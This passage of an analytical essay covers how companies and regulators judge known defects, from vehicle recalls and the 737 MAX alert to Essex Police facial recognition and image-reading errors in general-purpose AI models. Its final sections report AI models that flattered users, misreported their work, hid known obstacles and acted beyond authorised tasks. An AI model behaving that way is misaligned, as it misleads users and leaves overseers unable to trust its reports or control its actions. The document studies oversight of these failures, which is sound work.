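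NHTSA generally gives no weight to an absence of complaints, because people may have had a problem without reporting it. In this case it also received a comment from someone who saw lingering spots after exposure to Tesla headlights, and it counted the comment as a complaint. The agency believed, but could not confirm, that the cars were among those affected.

NHTSA denied the petition in July 2026. Its decision establishes only that Tesla had failed to show the lamps were harmless, not that they had caused harm. On 4 August, Tesla filed a new recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V507* (2026), covering 20,349 vehicles. The remedy was still under development, and Tesla planned to start writing to owners on 15 September, two and a half years after it first reported the problem.

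While preparing the new report, Tesla searched its service records and found another error. Tesla's *Chronology of the Noncompliance Determination* (2026) states that its service operation kept fitting the noncompliant lamps until 3 May 2024, nearly two months after the decision to recall them. This added 432 vehicles.

### Petitions about rear-view cameras

The closest cases to perception defects concern what a driver can see in a reversing camera's image. In 155 Mercedes cars, a text box reminding drivers to pay attention covered the top 10% of an object that must be fully visible in the federal test. Mercedes argued that a driver could still recognise a child from the remaining 90%, and the only public comment supported the company.

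NHTSA rejected the argument in *Mercedes-Benz USA, LLC, Denial of Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Noncompliance* (2025). It reasoned that the object was among the furthest from the car, so the box could hide an approaching vehicle or children playing in the distance. It added that slopes could make the view worse, and that the number of affected vehicles was not a primary consideration.

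The agency did not estimate how often the box would keep a driver from noticing someone. Mercedes could reasonably call this strict, but it had the burden of proof and had not produced an estimate either.

The maker of the Alfa Romeo Stelvio made a more specific argument about 43,701 cars whose guide lines covered part of a test object. It compared the hidden area with the smallest infant test dummy and argued that the lines covered too little to hide a small child. It also pointed out that the lines move as the car reverses. Comparing the hidden area with what the driver needs to see is better than quoting a percentage.

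The procedure is slow. NHTSA took five years to reach a decision on 155 Mercedes cars, and it was still inviting comments on the Stelvio in December 2024, more than three years after the first petition. If regulators used a similar procedure for AI systems with monthly updates, they would need a deadline for deciding and a rule about restrictions until then.

### The Boeing 737 MAX alert

Before the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing did not ask anyone outside the company to review its judgement about a missing cockpit alert. The alert was supposed to tell pilots when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave conflicting readings. These sensors measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing intended the alert to be standard on every MAX, but the display software activated it only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, and most airlines had not.

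Boeing said in May 2019 that its engineers had discovered the error in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. An internal review concluded that the missing alert did not adversely affect safety or operation, and Boeing put off the correction until the next planned display software update. Two members of Congress who were investigating the aircraft later said that Boeing had planned to wait until 2020.

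Boeing told the FAA about the missing alert only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA also judged the missing alert to be low risk, but said that telling airlines earlier would have helped reduce or eliminate possible confusion. Until then, many airlines did not know they were missing an alert they were supposed to have.

The alert was separate from MCAS, the flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down in both MAX crashes. MCAS acted on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and a working alert would not have stopped it. Indonesia's investigators still listed the missing alert among the contributing factors. Without the alert, the crew of an earlier flight could not report the disagreement, and maintenance staff lacked a clue that might have led them to the miscalibrated sensor.

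Boeing reasoned that pilots did not need the alert to fly safely. Even if that was correct, the alert could also have helped mechanics. Airlines know how their mechanics use cockpit messages, so they might have pointed this out if Boeing had told them about the defect in 2017.

Boeing found a defect in the 737 MAX after the plane had entered service. Aviation's current summary of open problems would not clearly have required Boeing to disclose it, because the summary covers problems that are open at the time of approval, and the manufacturer gives it to the regulator on request. A duty to disclose therefore has to cover defects that a developer discovers after release.

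### How much to publish

Publication lets outsiders examine the evidence about a defect. In the headlight case, a member of the public set out the weaknesses in Tesla's test in detail, though NHTSA might have noticed them on its own. Secrecy can keep a regulator from doing its job, as when Britain's data protection authority learned of the bias in police face searches more than a year after police chiefs did.

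Developers have a legitimate reason to keep test data and source code confidential, since these can help competitors. But a miss rate and a description of the trigger rarely reveal how a detector works, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for withholding them.

The risk of misuse is a better reason to delay publishing a defect if somebody would gain from triggering it. A burglar who learns that a warehouse camera misses people under umbrellas can use one to avoid detection. Hardly anyone would gain by making a hospital shuttle fail to brake. The warehouse camera's developer could tell the regulator and the guards immediately, and publish the trigger after the repair or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Without the fixed date, a developer could keep the defect secret by never repairing it.

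Disclosure can discourage people from reporting defects. If engineers expect their notes to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, they may write vaguely or discuss the problem only by phone. A company that searches hard for defects may also look less safe than one that does not, because it will publish a longer list.

Regulators can reduce this problem by protecting those who report. Under Part 556, a petition does not count as an admission that a defect exists. The FAA lets manufacturers voluntarily disclose apparent breaches of its rules, but its *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) excludes anyone who has falsified records. Candid companies also suffer less by comparison if every developer in an industry has to publish the same items. Some developers of general-purpose AI models already publish known weaknesses in system cards, though they largely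 choose what to include.

Different readers also need different amounts of detail. For the shuttles, the regulator and any outside reviewer should get the whole record, including Byrne's objection. The hospital needs the triggering conditions, the miss rates, the operating limits and the expiry date. Pedestrians need a sign at each crossing warning that a shuttle may not detect someone under an umbrella. The developer should not count that sign as a compensating measure until it has tested whether people read it and wait.

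## Who should verify the judgement

The reviewer who found the mistake in the shuttle record needed only the record and some arithmetic. For her finding to make a difference, she would also need to have no stake in the launch date, and somebody would have to act on it. Companies often call a check "independent" when it meets only one of these conditions.

### Independent of the design, the managers and the money

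IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, separates three kinds of independence:

- Technical: the checkers did not build the system, and they form their own understanding of the problem.
- Managerial: the checkers answer to different managers from the developers. They choose what to examine, and they can report without the developers' approval.
- Financial: someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget.

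Suppose the shuttle company asks an engineer from its bus division to review the umbrella defect. She is technically independent, but if the director who wants the shuttles running also sets her priorities, she has no managerial independence. If the shuttle project pays for her hours, the project manager can end the review by saying the budget has run out.

Technical independence matters because people who share an assumption overlook the same things. Uber's designers did not consider jaywalking pedestrians, and a checker who started from their list of requirements would probably have missed jaywalkers too.

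ISO 26262, the car makers' standard for malfunctions, grades independence from I0 to I3:

| Grade | Who does the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | A check is advisable but optional. If it takes place, someone other than the author does it |
| I1 | Someone other than the author must do it |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority over the release |

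The required grade usually rises with the hazard's rating. The overall safety assessment calls for I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. But the review of the hazard analysis, in which engineers assign the rating, always needs I3. Otherwise, a team that underrated a hazard would also reduce the scrutiny of its own mistake.

The same argument applies to calling a perception defect minor, because that label determines how closely anyone looks at the defect afterwards. A developer should therefore have someone at the I3 level read the reasoning behind the label even for defects that look trivial, though a short reading is enough for most of them.

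Even I3 does not require a checker from outside the company. The heads of safety and development can work in separate departments and still report to the same chief executive.

### Six possible checkers

| Checker | What it knows best | What it can see | What it stands to lose | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | The design and its history | Everything | Its schedule and two years' work | Only by persuading managers |
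| Internal safety group | The product and the company | Nearly everything, if colleagues cooperate | Promotion, and good relations with colleagues | If management has given it that power |
| Paid outside assessor | Test methods and similar products | What the contract provides | The next contract, or its reputation | Only if the law or a customer requires its certificate |
| Customer | The place and the people using the system | The system's behaviour, rarely its internals | Money already spent, and its own legal position | It can refuse to buy or use the system |
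| Public laboratory | Measurement | What it can test | Its scientific reputation, and some future commissions | No |
| Regulator | The law, and incidents across the industry | What the law lets it demand | Public trust and political support | Yes, if the law requires approval. Otherwise it can usually act only after release |

There is a serious case for letting the developer make the judgement itself, first because it knows the system better than an outsider does. If a detector begins to miss cyclists after an update, its engineers may remember that they changed the image compression and find the cause in an afternoon. An outsider could need weeks to learn enough to ask about compression.

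Outside checks also take time, and delay can hurt people. If a defect injures one person a month and a check delays the repair by two weeks, the expected harm is half an injury. If the judgement is wrong, the developer pays for recalls, lawsuits and lost customers, while an outside assessor may lose only a fee.

These are good reasons for developers to run the tests and explain the results, but weaker reasons for giving them the final say. Checkers can let urgent repairs through first and review them afterwards. Liability makes a developer careful only if victims can trace the harm to the defect. A pedestrian knows that a car hit her, but a man questioned by police after a false match may never learn that software produced the match. A lawsuit can also take years, and the manager who approved the release may have left by then.

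An outsider has no launch date to meet or past decision to defend. A team that has spent two years on a camera-only design has a motive to count an ambiguous test result as a pass, and even honest people do this without noticing.

A paid assessor has a different motive, because the client can take its next contract elsewhere. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants they audited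 cut their pollution.

Software assessors may be more honest than those auditors were, but the experiment suggests that the remedy is to change who chooses and pays the assessor, and to repeat some of the tests.

Regulators struggle to get the skill and information they need to verify a judgement. The FAA delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. According to a US House committee, 39% of respondents to an internal survey in 2016 had experienced undue pressure. Boeing also increased how far its MCAS software could move the tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that key FAA certification engineers said they had not known about this change, so they could not use their skill to assess it.

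Given these strengths, it makes sense for the developer to do the testing and for an internal group at the I3 level to check the judgement on every known defect. An outsider whom the project neither chooses nor pays should also check the judgement on any defect that could seriously hurt someone. The regulator needs the power to demand the data and to send the system to a public laboratory, which is easier than employing experts on every kind of detector.

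### Self-certification and type approval

In the United States, no federal agency approves a car's safety before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA tests some cars, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. NHTSA wrote most of these standards for cars with human drivers. A company can therefore truthfully certify a driverless car without measuring how well it detects pedestrians in fog. States can require their own permits, as California does, but federal regulators usually start examining a perception defect after incidents on the road.

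In the European Union, a national authority must first approve each vehicle type. It relies on tests carried out by itself or by a "technical service", a testing organisation it has designated. Approval in one member state is valid in all member states. For fully automated vehicles, a 2022 regulation also requires an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept, an audit of its safety management and tests of the vehicle.

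Someone outside the company can therefore ask about a known defect before release. But the manufacturer can choose among the national authorities, normally pays for the tests, and may know in advance what they will be. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests on both sides of the Atlantic because their software detected when they were being tested and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University measured emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads for a non-profit organisation. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, exceeded the American limit for nitrogen oxides, one by up to 35 times.

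A perception system could pass in a similar way without any fraud if its developers tuned it on the dummy and track the authority uses. The EU has since given the European Commission the power to test cars already on the market and fine manufacturers.

Type approval is also harder to combine with monthly software updates, since a change that affects the approved functions needs a new decision. Europe has fewer road deaths per person than the United States, but this does not show which system of checking works better, because speeds, vehicles and roads also differ.

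### Biometric systems under the EU AI Act

A conformity assessment is how a provider shows, before sale or use, that a product meets its legal requirements. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the provider carries out the assessment alone. The exception is biometric systems, which include remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for faces on a list.

A provider of such a system may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. If these do not exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body, an assessor that a member state has designated. For a system that police or immigration authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

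The notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It gets access to the training and test data, can ask for more tests, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. Its certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years, and the provider needs approval for changes that could affect compliance.

These duties start in December 2027. Except in police and immigration cases, the provider chooses the notified body, so the lesson from Gujarat applies here too. The procedure also concentrates on the provider's product, while the police decide which cameras, photographs and threshold to use. The Act does not apply in Britain, where a police force had to work out for itself how to check an algorithm it had bought.

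### Essex: a threshold from another company's algorithm

Essex Police began using live facial recognition regularly in August 2024, with an algorithm from the Israeli company Corsight. The software alerts officers if a passer-by resembles someone on the day's watchlist, which has averaged about 2,000 photographs.

Public bodies in Britain have a legal duty to consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that police must take reasonable steps to find out what they do not know about these effects. Jennings (2026) explains in *Equality impact assessment* that Essex Police asked its supplier for test results because there was no agreed national standard.

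In its earlier assessment, the force promised a threshold of "0.6 or above", at which false positive rates would be equitable across groups. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* traced that figure to tests of a different algorithm, NEC's NeoFace. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran those tests for the Metropolitan Police (NPL, 2023). A score of 0.6 from one algorithm need not mean the same as 0.6 from another. According to Jennings, the force instead used a threshold of 0.55 (written as 55) for every deployment.

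The supplier also cited tests by NIST, the US standards institute, which found a false match rate of 0.0011 for Black women and 0.0005 for white women. The supplier said this difference was the lowest of any algorithm tested. Computer Weekly found no support for that claim in NIST's public data, where at least 21 algorithms showed less bias by another measure. Corsight called the article misleading but did not say which facts were wrong.

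Those rates also apply to comparing one photograph with one other. Software that compared each passer-by with 2,000 photographs at those rates would produce between one and two false matches per person. Essex reported four false alerts among 2.6 million faces in its first 76 deployments, so the quoted rates evidently belong to a much more lenient setting, and we can learn little from them about the one in use.

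The force ran its own test in July 2024, with officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, and recorded no false positives at a threshold of 0.45. But in reply to a freedom of information request, it confirmed that by 16 January 2025, five months after it began scanning crowds, it had neither done nor commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing.

### The pause

The first false alert came in Southend in October 2024, when officers approached the wrong person. The force blamed a low-resolution thumbnail on the watchlist. It also reran the footage at a threshold of 0.40 and matched four more people. Staff compared the pictures and tentatively concluded that the stricter threshold used that day had missed four wanted people. However, NPL's later measurements, applied to that day's crowd and watchlist, suggest about one to eight false alerts at 0.40, depending on the crowd's ethnic make-up,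 so some of the four may have been lookalikes.

Three more false alerts followed between 18 and 26 August 2025. One involved another poor image, but the last involved a good-sized profile picture of a missing child and scored 75, so raising the threshold to 60 would not have prevented it.

Deployments stopped on 26 August. Jennings links the pause to the three false alerts but also lists it among the responses to a Cambridge University study. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) attributes it to the Cambridge study. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives a third reason, an ICO audit, but that audit took place in November. The first two explanations can both be true. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from the ICO's audit report, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over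 bias and accuracy risks*.

### Two tests with different verdicts

Essex now had two outside evaluations, one by Cambridge and one by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* (Wilding and Booth) and *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* (Biometric Update) give Cambridge's main results. NPL's results are in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

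| | Cambridge | NPL |
|---|---|---|
| People | 188 actors | 401 actors, extras and police cadets |
| Setting | Police vans during live deployments in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Recordings from London and Cardiff, summer 2022, run through the software later |
| Wanted faces found at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Difference by ethnicity | Black people about 10 points above white people, statistically significant | Black people 90.8%, white people 87.6%, not significant |
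| False alerts | Six, four of them for Black participants | Seven at threshold 55, none for white participants |

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. NPL measured a gap of 3.2 points, but its published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 7 points, so the test could not rule out a gap of several points.

The size of a gap also depends on how many people the software finds overall. Suppose match scores follow a bell curve, and Black participants' scores are higher by a fixed fraction of the curve's width. A shift that raises detection from 48% to 58% in poor conditions would then raise it from 87.6% to only about 92% in good ones, because few people are left to find. This 4.4-point gap is well within NPL's interval, and NPL's test had only about an even chance of detecting it, so the two teams may have measured the same bias.

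The overall detection rates are harder to reconcile. NPL's participants walked past on bright days, and the watchlist used custody-style photographs taken the same day. NPL's detection rate varied from 84% to 93% by location and date alone, slightly more than it varied by ethnicity and sex. More Black participants came on the day with the highest rate, which may have produced part of the ethnic gap.

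Cambridge's result also has a weakness, because each actor walked past many times. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* reports 2,251 observations, about 12 per actor. If every observation were an independent attempt to find a wanted face, the 10-point gap would have a margin of error of about 5 points. If each actor always succeeded or always failed, the margin would be about 17 points, and the result would not be significant. The actual margin lies between these two, so the strength of the result depends on how the analysis handled repeated walks. NPL avoided this problem by calculating a rate for each person first.

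The false alerts are also clustered. NPL's averages imply that one Black woman triggered five of the seven, so these alerts are weak evidence about Black women in general. At thresholds of 50 and below, there were more false alerts to analyse, and the differences between groups were significant. Cambridge thought its four out of six "unlikely to be due to chance alone", but treated the finding as suggestive.

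Essex Police nevertheless wrote that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identification. This summary is too favourable, because the two studies produced very few false alerts and most of those were for Black people.

### When independent checkers disagree

A decision-maker with two conflicting reports should first compare the estimates and their margins of error, because a significant result and a non-significant one can be compatible. They should then ask which test more closely resembles the planned use. For Essex, Cambridge's test does, because it used the force's own equipment in Essex. NPL's test is better for comparing algorithms, because it ran NEC's and Corsight's on the same recordings.

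The two teams should then agree on an experiment that would distinguish between their explanations. If Cambridge's recordings still exist, NPL could process them using its own method. If the software again finds only half the actors, conditions in Chelmsford probably explain the low rate. If it finds nearly 90%, the live system or the first analysis needs attention.

In November 2025, the county's Data Ethics Committee (2025) similarly advised the force not to ignore either study and to bring the two teams together to explain the difference. Essex Police consulted its supplier and the police chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, but does not mention a joint explanation from the teams in its account.

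Taylor advised against thresholds below 50 or above 55. He added that a threshold of 51 would find 1.7% more wanted people, but that this might not justify 0.23% more false alarms. The 0.23% figure fits NPL's results for a watchlist of 180,000 photographs. NPL expects false alerts to fall in proportion to the size of the list, so with Essex's usual list of 2,000, lowering the threshold to 51 would produce about one extra false alert per 39,000 faces. Cambridge had also suggested that the force could safely lower the threshold. The force kept it at 55, which protects innocent passers-by but leaves more wanted people unfound.

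Until the checkers resolve a disagreement, the developer or user should plan for the worse plausible result if the precaution has few drawbacks. Essex did this when it paused its use of the software, though this meant forgoing some arrests. The force resumed in April 2026, after Corsight said it had reduced the disparity. Essex reported no independent retest of the changed software, so this assurance came from the supplier, like those the force had relied on in 2024.

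Corsight has since announced 57 arrests and no false matches in 353,000 scanned faces. Even at the rate Essex reported before the pause, there was a 58% chance of seeing no false matches. Counts of false matches also cannot show whether the software still finds wanted Black people more often than wanted white people. To check that, the force would need to know which people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed, and it does not routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists.

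An organisation can cite a check of another organisation's system as evidence before that check has happened. In January 2026, Kent Police (2026) listed an independent academic review of the Essex evaluation among the evidence for its own use of the technology. A month later, Essex still gave the date of the same professor's equitability assessment as "to be agreed".

### Do outside checks prevent harm?

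Outside reviewers often find problems. The ICO made 107 recommendations on facial recognition across five police forces, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. NPL measured the bias in searches of national custody photographs. But police reversed their response to that finding within weeks, so a correct finding does not guarantee less harm.

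Evidence that checks prevent harm comes mostly from other fields. One example is the Gujarat experiment. Another is a 2012 study by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, which compared Californian workplaces chosen at random for inspection with similar ones that were not inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces. Those inspectors could impose fines and were looking for familiar hazards such as unguarded machines.

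No comparable experiment appears to exist for perception systems, with some releases randomly assigned an outside check and others not. The case for outside checks of AI perception therefore rests on analogy and individual episodes. This evidence is enough to justify outside checks where an error could kill or imprison someone, but it is weak support for requiring them for every minor defect.

### What a checker needs

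An independent checker can still fail if the developer controls what it sees. A check worth relying on has these conditions:

- **The deployed version.** The checker tests the software, sensors and settings that people will actually meet, and tests again after any change that could affect the defect. Essex relied on results for another company's algorithm, and later on a supplier's word about an updated one.
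- **Raw data.** Averages can hide the fact that one person caused most of the false alerts. The checker needs the score and outcome of every trial, including the trials that the developer excluded.
- **Freedom to choose tests.** The engineers who caught Volkswagen drove the cars on ordinary roads instead of repeating the official test. A checker of the hospital shuttles should be able to ask for heavy rain.
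- **A written answer to each objection.** The answer has to address the objection itself, which the shuttle director's reply to Byrne did not.
- **The right to publish or escalate.** Essex knew both results by November 2025, but the public had to wait until March 2026. The contract should set a publication date that the client cannot move. If a danger is too urgent to wait for that date, the checker should be free to go straight to the regulator without asking the developer.

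## Known defects in general-purpose AI models

Someone checking a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude, knows much less about how it will be used than someone checking the hospital shuttles, who knows their purpose, speed and routes. People give these models photographs, scanned letters and screenshots, and ask for anything from a recipe to a tax return. The developer has no complete list of these uses, so it can't call an image-reading error minor based on how it affects a single task.

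Suppose a model sometimes reads a small 1 as a 7. The error does no harm when someone asks the model to describe an old cinema poster, but a nurse who uses it to read a photo of an infusion pump's display could give a patient seven times the dose.

Aviation regulators tell suppliers to class a problem as significant if it might be serious in some installations. Under that rule, nearly every image-reading error in a general-purpose model would be significant, so the label would not help anyone decide what to repair first. A developer could instead choose some reference uses, such as paying a bill, reading a medicine label and describing a street to a blind person, and judge the defect separately in each. The developer would still miss some uses, so other companies would need its error rates to judge the defect in their own uses.

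### From a misread digit to a wrong payment

The harm is easiest to trace when the model is an agent, which acts through software instead of only answering questions. In this invented example, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers.

1. The agent takes a screenshot of an invoice for £1,240. The screenshot is 3,840 pixels wide, and the software halves its width before the model processes it. Digits that were 14 pixels high are now 7.
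2. The model reads the total as £7,240. This is the perception error.
3. The agent compares £7,240 with the company's limit for payments without human approval, which is £10,000, and goes ahead.
4. It types 7,240 into the bank's form and takes another screenshot to check its work. The form shows 7,240, which matches the figure it read earlier.
5. It sends the money and reports that it has paid the invoice in full.

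Every step after the misreading would be correct if the invoice were for £7,240. The check in step 4 misses the error because it compares the form with the agent's reading, not with the invoice. Looking again at the same shrunken image might also miss it.

Compensating measures are better if they don't depend on the model reading the image correctly. The company can take the total from the invoice file's text, if the file contains any, or from its own purchase order. It can also have an ordinary program add up the items. If the items cost £800 and £440, the program will reject a total of £7,240.

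Shrinking the image also creates a risk that the agent will click in the wrong place. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide for programmers, explains how the company resizes images and how to make the returned positions line up with the original. If a programmer skips that step in the example, the agent will click at (900, 500) when the button is at (1,800, 1,000). It may then press "Approve" instead of "Cancel", even though the model read the screen correctly.

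Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent misreads one screen in 1,000, independently each time, a task with 200 screens has an 18% chance of containing at least one misreading. Many misreadings will be harmless, and a later screen may expose others. The model's developer can measure the error rate, but if the agent makes payments, only the company that built the agent can find out how many misreadings cause a wrong payment.

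### What developers tell users

Developers publish lists of things their models read badly. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT is unsuitable for interpreting specialised medical images such as CT scans. It also warns of trouble with Japanese and Korean text, rotated text, and graphs that distinguish lines by colour or by solid, dashed and dotted styles.

Anthropic has warned that Claude may make mistakes with images that are rotated, low-quality or smaller than 200 pixels. It also said that Claude might misread layouts such as clock faces and chess positions, and that its object counts are approximate. These warnings date from 2025 at the latest, but *Visual Intelligence in Claude*, a guide from the software company Stream, attributes similar limits to newer documentation. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists spatial reasoning, counting and small text among the weaknesses of its Nova models.

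These lists help a careful user by naming conditions in which errors are more likely, but they don't give error rates. "Approximate", for example, could mean that a model shown 50 screws counts 49 or 30.

OpenAI also gives programmers ways to reduce the errors. Its *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* covers small visual details that "often get lost" and recommends giving the model a programming tool when a person would zoom, crop or rotate the image before answering. The payment agent could use the tool to enlarge the total before reading it, though this would take some extra time.

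The "Vision" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not give the missing error rates. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests when it releases the model, and OpenAI devoted a whole card to image input in 2023. The tests in the Astra card's "Vision" section combine text and images in forbidden requests and measure whether the model responds safely, so a model could pass them all and still read £1,240 as £7,240.

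In the same section, OpenAI says Astra generally improved on its predecessor and that a decline in the "hate" category was not statistically significant. The lack of significance does not rule out a real decline. OpenAI is more careful about its alignment results elsewhere in the card. Six days after publication, it added a caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

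### Counting, layouts, charts and small targets

Outside researchers have measured some of these weaknesses, although their results quickly become outdated. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on altered versions of familiar things, such as a logo with four stripes instead of three. The models counted correctly only about 17% of the time on average. They tended to give the usual number, which suggests that training on thousands of ordinary logos influenced their answers more than the picture did.

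This kind of error is particularly awkward for anyone checking documents, because they read an invoice to catch any difference from the usual one, even a single digit.

*MMSI-Bench* (2025) tested AI models on spatial relations, such as where one object is relative to another, with questions that require combining several images. People answered 97% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI's o3 model answered about 40% correctly.

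Results on screens and charts improved much faster. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) tests whether models can find a particular control in screenshots of professional software, where the control covers 0.07% of the image on average. When the benchmark came out in January, the best existing model found about 19% of the controls. In December, OpenAI reported about 86% for GPT-5.2. It also reported about 89% on questions about charts from scientific papers, on which people had scored about 80%. OpenAI ran these later tests itself and let the model use programming tools, so a customer who uses the model without them may get worse results.

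By September 2026, developers were emphasising performance on whole tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for its predecessor. An agent can fail such a task because it misread the screen, made a poor plan or ran out of time, so the score doesn't show how often the model misreads the screen.

A 2025 result is therefore not enough to call today's models bad at counting, and a better average doesn't show that a particular defect is gone. A company that needs to know how often its agent confuses 1 with 7 has to test that on its own screens.

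### A warning or a decision?

A limitation published on a help page shows that the developer knew of a weakness. It doesn't show that anyone measured the weakness, traced its effects, compared the risk with a limit or accepted the remaining risk. The shuttle record documented all of these steps and included a name and an expiry date. A developer may keep similar records internally.

Developers can reasonably reply that they cannot know every use of their models, so they describe the weaknesses and leave the judgement to people who know how the answers will be used. OpenAI tells programmers to "account for the model's limitations when using its answers". According to *Vision (Claude)*, a guide from the software company PromptLayer, Anthropic advises against using Claude's image reading for tasks that require perfect precision.

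That division of labour could work if the customers who have to judge the defect also received the error rates. Otherwise every customer has to measure the same defect again, which small customers won't do.

The warnings also rely on somebody reading the answer before anything happens. A person who asks how many chairs are in a photograph can check the photograph, but nobody checks when an agent acts on its own reading. OpenAI's examples of what Astra can do on a computer include updating customer records and filling in a Form 1040, the main US income tax return. The warnings about CT scans and upside-down images do not cover an ordinary tax form. But a wrong digit on a tax return matters, and a developer cannot say that it did not foresee a use it advertises. At least for advertised uses, the developer itself should judge whether the defect is acceptable and record that judgement.

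### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has said more about how it weighed two flaws unrelated to perception. In one case a model flattered its users, and in the other a model exceeded its instructions. These cases are useful here only because they show how a developer treats a known or suspected flaw when there are good reasons to release the model.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release it.

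OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. The company released the new version because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

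By 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, is more sympathetic to the company. It estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and notes that models often seem odd in ways that are hard to describe.

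Both views can be right. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of updates are seriously flawed, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed ones and 30% of the good ones. When testers feel uneasy, the chance that the update is flawed rises from 5% to about 12%. That is too low to justify cancelling every such release, but more than enough to justify taking a few days to find out what is bothering them.

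The good results from the user trial were also weaker evidence than they seemed. For the update, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its trials used the same kind of rating. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and the increase will count as an improvement in a trial that uses those ratings. Similarly, a developer who trained an image reader on labels from one careless contractor should not test it on that contractor's labels.

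OpenAI then changed its rule, promising to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is indirect or qualitative and the trial results are good. Image-reading errors could count as unreliability, though OpenAI did not mention them. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, by a writer whose team had built tests of model behaviour, questions whether a test for sycophancy would have settled the matter even if OpenAI had run one.

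### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

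Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, she also said the new model was less "lazy", meaning it gave up less readily on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Setting a detection threshold involves a similar trade-off.

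This looks like the better decision. OpenAI identified the behaviour in tests, compared it with a bar and held back a product just before its annual developers' conference. But outsiders can't check that judgement without knowing where the bar was, how far below it the model fell and whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results, and the press accounts omit all three.

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The system card has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

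OpenAI therefore released a model with a known flaw in how it reports its work, seven weeks after shelving another partly because of that flaw. In between, OpenAI may have made the flaw much smaller, added safeguards that make it tolerable, or changed its standard for release. Publishing the same measurement for GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2, along with the acceptable limit, would show which of these happened.

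The flaw would also affect the payment agent. If the agent guessed at part of an invoice it could not read and did not report the problem, the company would lose a chance to catch the error.

### An outside review of a safety case

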